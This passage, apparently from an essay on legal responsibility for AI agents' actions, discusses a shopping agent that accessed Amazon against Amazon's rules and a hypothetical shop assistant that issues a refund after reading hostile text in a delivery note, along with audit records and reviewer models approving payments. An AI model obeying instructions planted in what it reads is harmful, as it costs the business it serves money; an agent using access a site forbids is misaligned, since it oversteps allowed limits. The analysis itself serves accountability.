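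The shopping agent's requests caused the access, which the customer permitted and Amazon prohibited. Even a perfect record of those requests would not determine whose permission counted. Records would have the same limit if the shop's assistant issued a refund because of hostile text in a delivery note. Replay could show that the text caused the refund, and the record could show that the shop's limits allowed it. But whether the shop could recover the money from the attacker, or from the company that supplied the assistant, would depend on the law and the shop's contracts.

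The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says that responsibility is unsettled in the United States, and suggests asking which person or company was in the best position to prevent the harm. This resembles the search for the binding output, but it has to identify someone who can pay damages, so it can't end at a reviewer model. If a reviewer model's approval was the last output that could have stopped a payment, a court would want to know who chose that model, who wrote its policy and who gave the agent access to the account, which a record of the tool calls alone won't show.
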